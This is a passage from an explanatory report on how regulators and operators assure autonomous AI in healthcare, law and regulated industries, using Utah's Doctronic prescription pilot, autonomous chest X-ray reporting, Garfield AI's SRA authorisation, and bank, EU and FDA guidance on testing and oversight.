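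Escalation can't solve this problem because, as Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* (quoted in Nonalgorithmic), "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The insurer's agent has a much easier job, since the order and delivery record contain nearly everything needed to check a payment.

The state's memorandum makes a decent case for continuing anyway. In ordinary practice, a covering doctor often works through a queue of renewals with limited review of each patient, and Utah's pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Requiring a full record would also exclude some of the people the service might help most, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. The state's AI office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a doctor, but not require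 either.

It is fair to compare the AI with the care people actually get, but the memorandum also concedes that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, the kind of care Doctronic provides. A tired doctor working through a queue can at least open the patient's record when something looks odd.

The memorandum is also inconsistent about how safe the drug list is. It states that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, then proposes blood tests for patients who take certain blood thinners or the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also recommends removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. These changes are sensible, but they came four months after the launch, and discovering the need for them so late was reasonably safe because of prior review.

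It was also unclear who was responsible for mistakes. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. An assurance case needs an owner who answers for mistakes, and a company that disclaims liability for them doesn't meet that requirement.

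As an assurance case, the pilot has a detailed plan and useful restrictions, but it lacks a numerical claim and began without an independent check. According to the March commentary, no independent evaluation was planned. Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state.

The agreement's original 12 months ended in late October. It allows one extension of up to a year, and Nonalgorithmic still described the service as running in November, so the state has presumably granted the extension.

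Utah has approved new trials. One lets an AI issue first-time prescriptions for acne, but doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). The new programme also includes outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

### Reporting normal chest X-rays

Some software already reports chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only those it classifies as normal with high confidence. It sends the rest to a radiologist, a form of selective release. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification to work this way in 2022.

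Plesner and colleagues tested a commercial tool of this kind in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), with X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists decided the correct answer for each. The tool identified 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, or 99.1%, compared with only about 72% in the hospitals' original reports. Its confidence was high enough to clear 120 of the 429 normal X-rays.

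A hospital that wants to stop reviewing those reports needs to know how often they would be wrong. The tool would have reported 130 X-rays as normal, but ten of them (7.7%) were abnormal, even though it missed under 1% of all abnormal X-rays. The researchers classed only one of the ten as critical.

The error rate was high partly because 72% of these patients had abnormal X-rays. Suppose a clinic used the same tool on 1,000 people, of whom only 100 had an abnormal X-ray. The tool would clear about 252 of the 900 normal X-rays and wrongly clear roughly one of the abnormal ones, so about 0.4% of its unreviewed reports would be wrong. The clinic would have to confirm this on its own patients, since their abnormalities might be harder to spot.

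The X-ray study is better evidence than Doctronic's because the specialists determined the correct answers without relying on information the tool had gathered, and because the study measured how well the existing process did on the same cases. The saving is modest, though, since the tool would have taken over only 8.5% of the X-rays.

### Garfield AI

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield AI. The firm uses a language model to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court.

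The SRA asked how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and deal with facts the AI invents. The system needs the client's approval before each step, and it can't propose case law, which language models are especially prone to making up. Named solicitors remain accountable for what it produces, and the firm must have the usual professional insurance.

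The SRA's conditions cover how the firm operates, and its announcement gives no error rate or number of test cases, so the authorisation does not prove that the AI is accurate. Relying on such conditions may be reasonable for small debts, where a mistake usually costs a limited amount and the client can claim against an insured firm.

The client's approval is also a weak check on legal errors. A café owner can see whether a letter demands the right sum for an unpaid catering bill, but may not notice that it names the customer's parent company instead of the customer. Barring the system from proposing case law is a stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake.

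A person approves each step at the firm, so it isn't a clear example of unreviewed operation. It still shows that a regulator may accept AI in sensitive work if the task is narrow and an identifiable person is responsible for the result.

### What supervisors ask for

#### Banks

The model risk guidance that US bank regulators issued in April 2026 reportedly excludes generative and agentic AI. If so, a bank can't cite compliance with it as evidence that its agent is safe. The exclusion doesn't permit banks to run agents unchecked, because they remain responsible for their payments and records whatever software they use.

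The regulators' earlier guidance, from 2011, is still a useful template for an agent's assurance case. The regulators asked banks to show that a model's design suited its purpose, to monitor the model in use, and to compare its outputs with actual outcomes. They also called for "effective challenge", which means critical review by people who understand the model, are independent enough to object, and have enough influence to get it changed. The insurer's internal auditor needs the same understanding, independence and influence, including the power to delay a release after finding a problem.

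#### Drug manufacture in the EU

The European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, its rules on AI in drug manufacture, in July 2025. For work that could directly affect patients, product quality or the integrity of data, the draft allows only models that don't learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. It says manufacturers shouldn't use large language models for such work, but may use them for less critical tasks if a qualified person makes sure the outputs are suitable.

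Under the draft, a manufacturer must define the model's task and pass marks before testing, and test the model on data that wasn't used to build it. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces. This standard is much stricter than the insurer's 2% limit, and would take about 21,000 graded invoices to meet instead of 1,000. The extra effort makes sense when a mistake could contaminate a batch of vaccine, but would waste money when a mistake costs €60.

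One of the draft's best ideas is that a manufacturer that tests a model less thoroughly because an operator will check its output must monitor the operator's performance, as it would for any other manual task. The evidence from Doctronic's first phase would look much stronger if the state knew how many unsafe renewals the reviewing doctors caught.

#### The FDA's credibility framework

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI that companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its method for deciding how much evidence a model needs also works well for invoice agents and Doctronic's renewals, although the guidance doesn't cover them.

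The company first defines the question and the model's exact role in answering it. It then assesses the risk from the model's influence (how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision. The company plans tests to match that risk, runs them, records the results and decides whether the model is adequate for the job.

In one FDA example, a model predicts which patients in a drug trial are unlikely to have a life-threatening reaction and can go home without overnight monitoring. If its prediction alone determines who goes home, the model's influence is high, and so is the consequence of sending the wrong person home. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials independently before releasing the batch. A mistake could still be serious, but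 the decision depends less on the model.

The insurer's agent has a lot of influence over each payment, though the payment program's checks reduce it, and an error does little harm. A test of 1,000 invoices is proportionate to that risk. Doctronic's AI and the possible harm to a patient could be the same in the first and third phases, but the AI would have far more influence once doctors stopped approving each renewal. Evidence that is good enough to continue the trial while doctors approve renewals therefore isn't enough to justify removing them.
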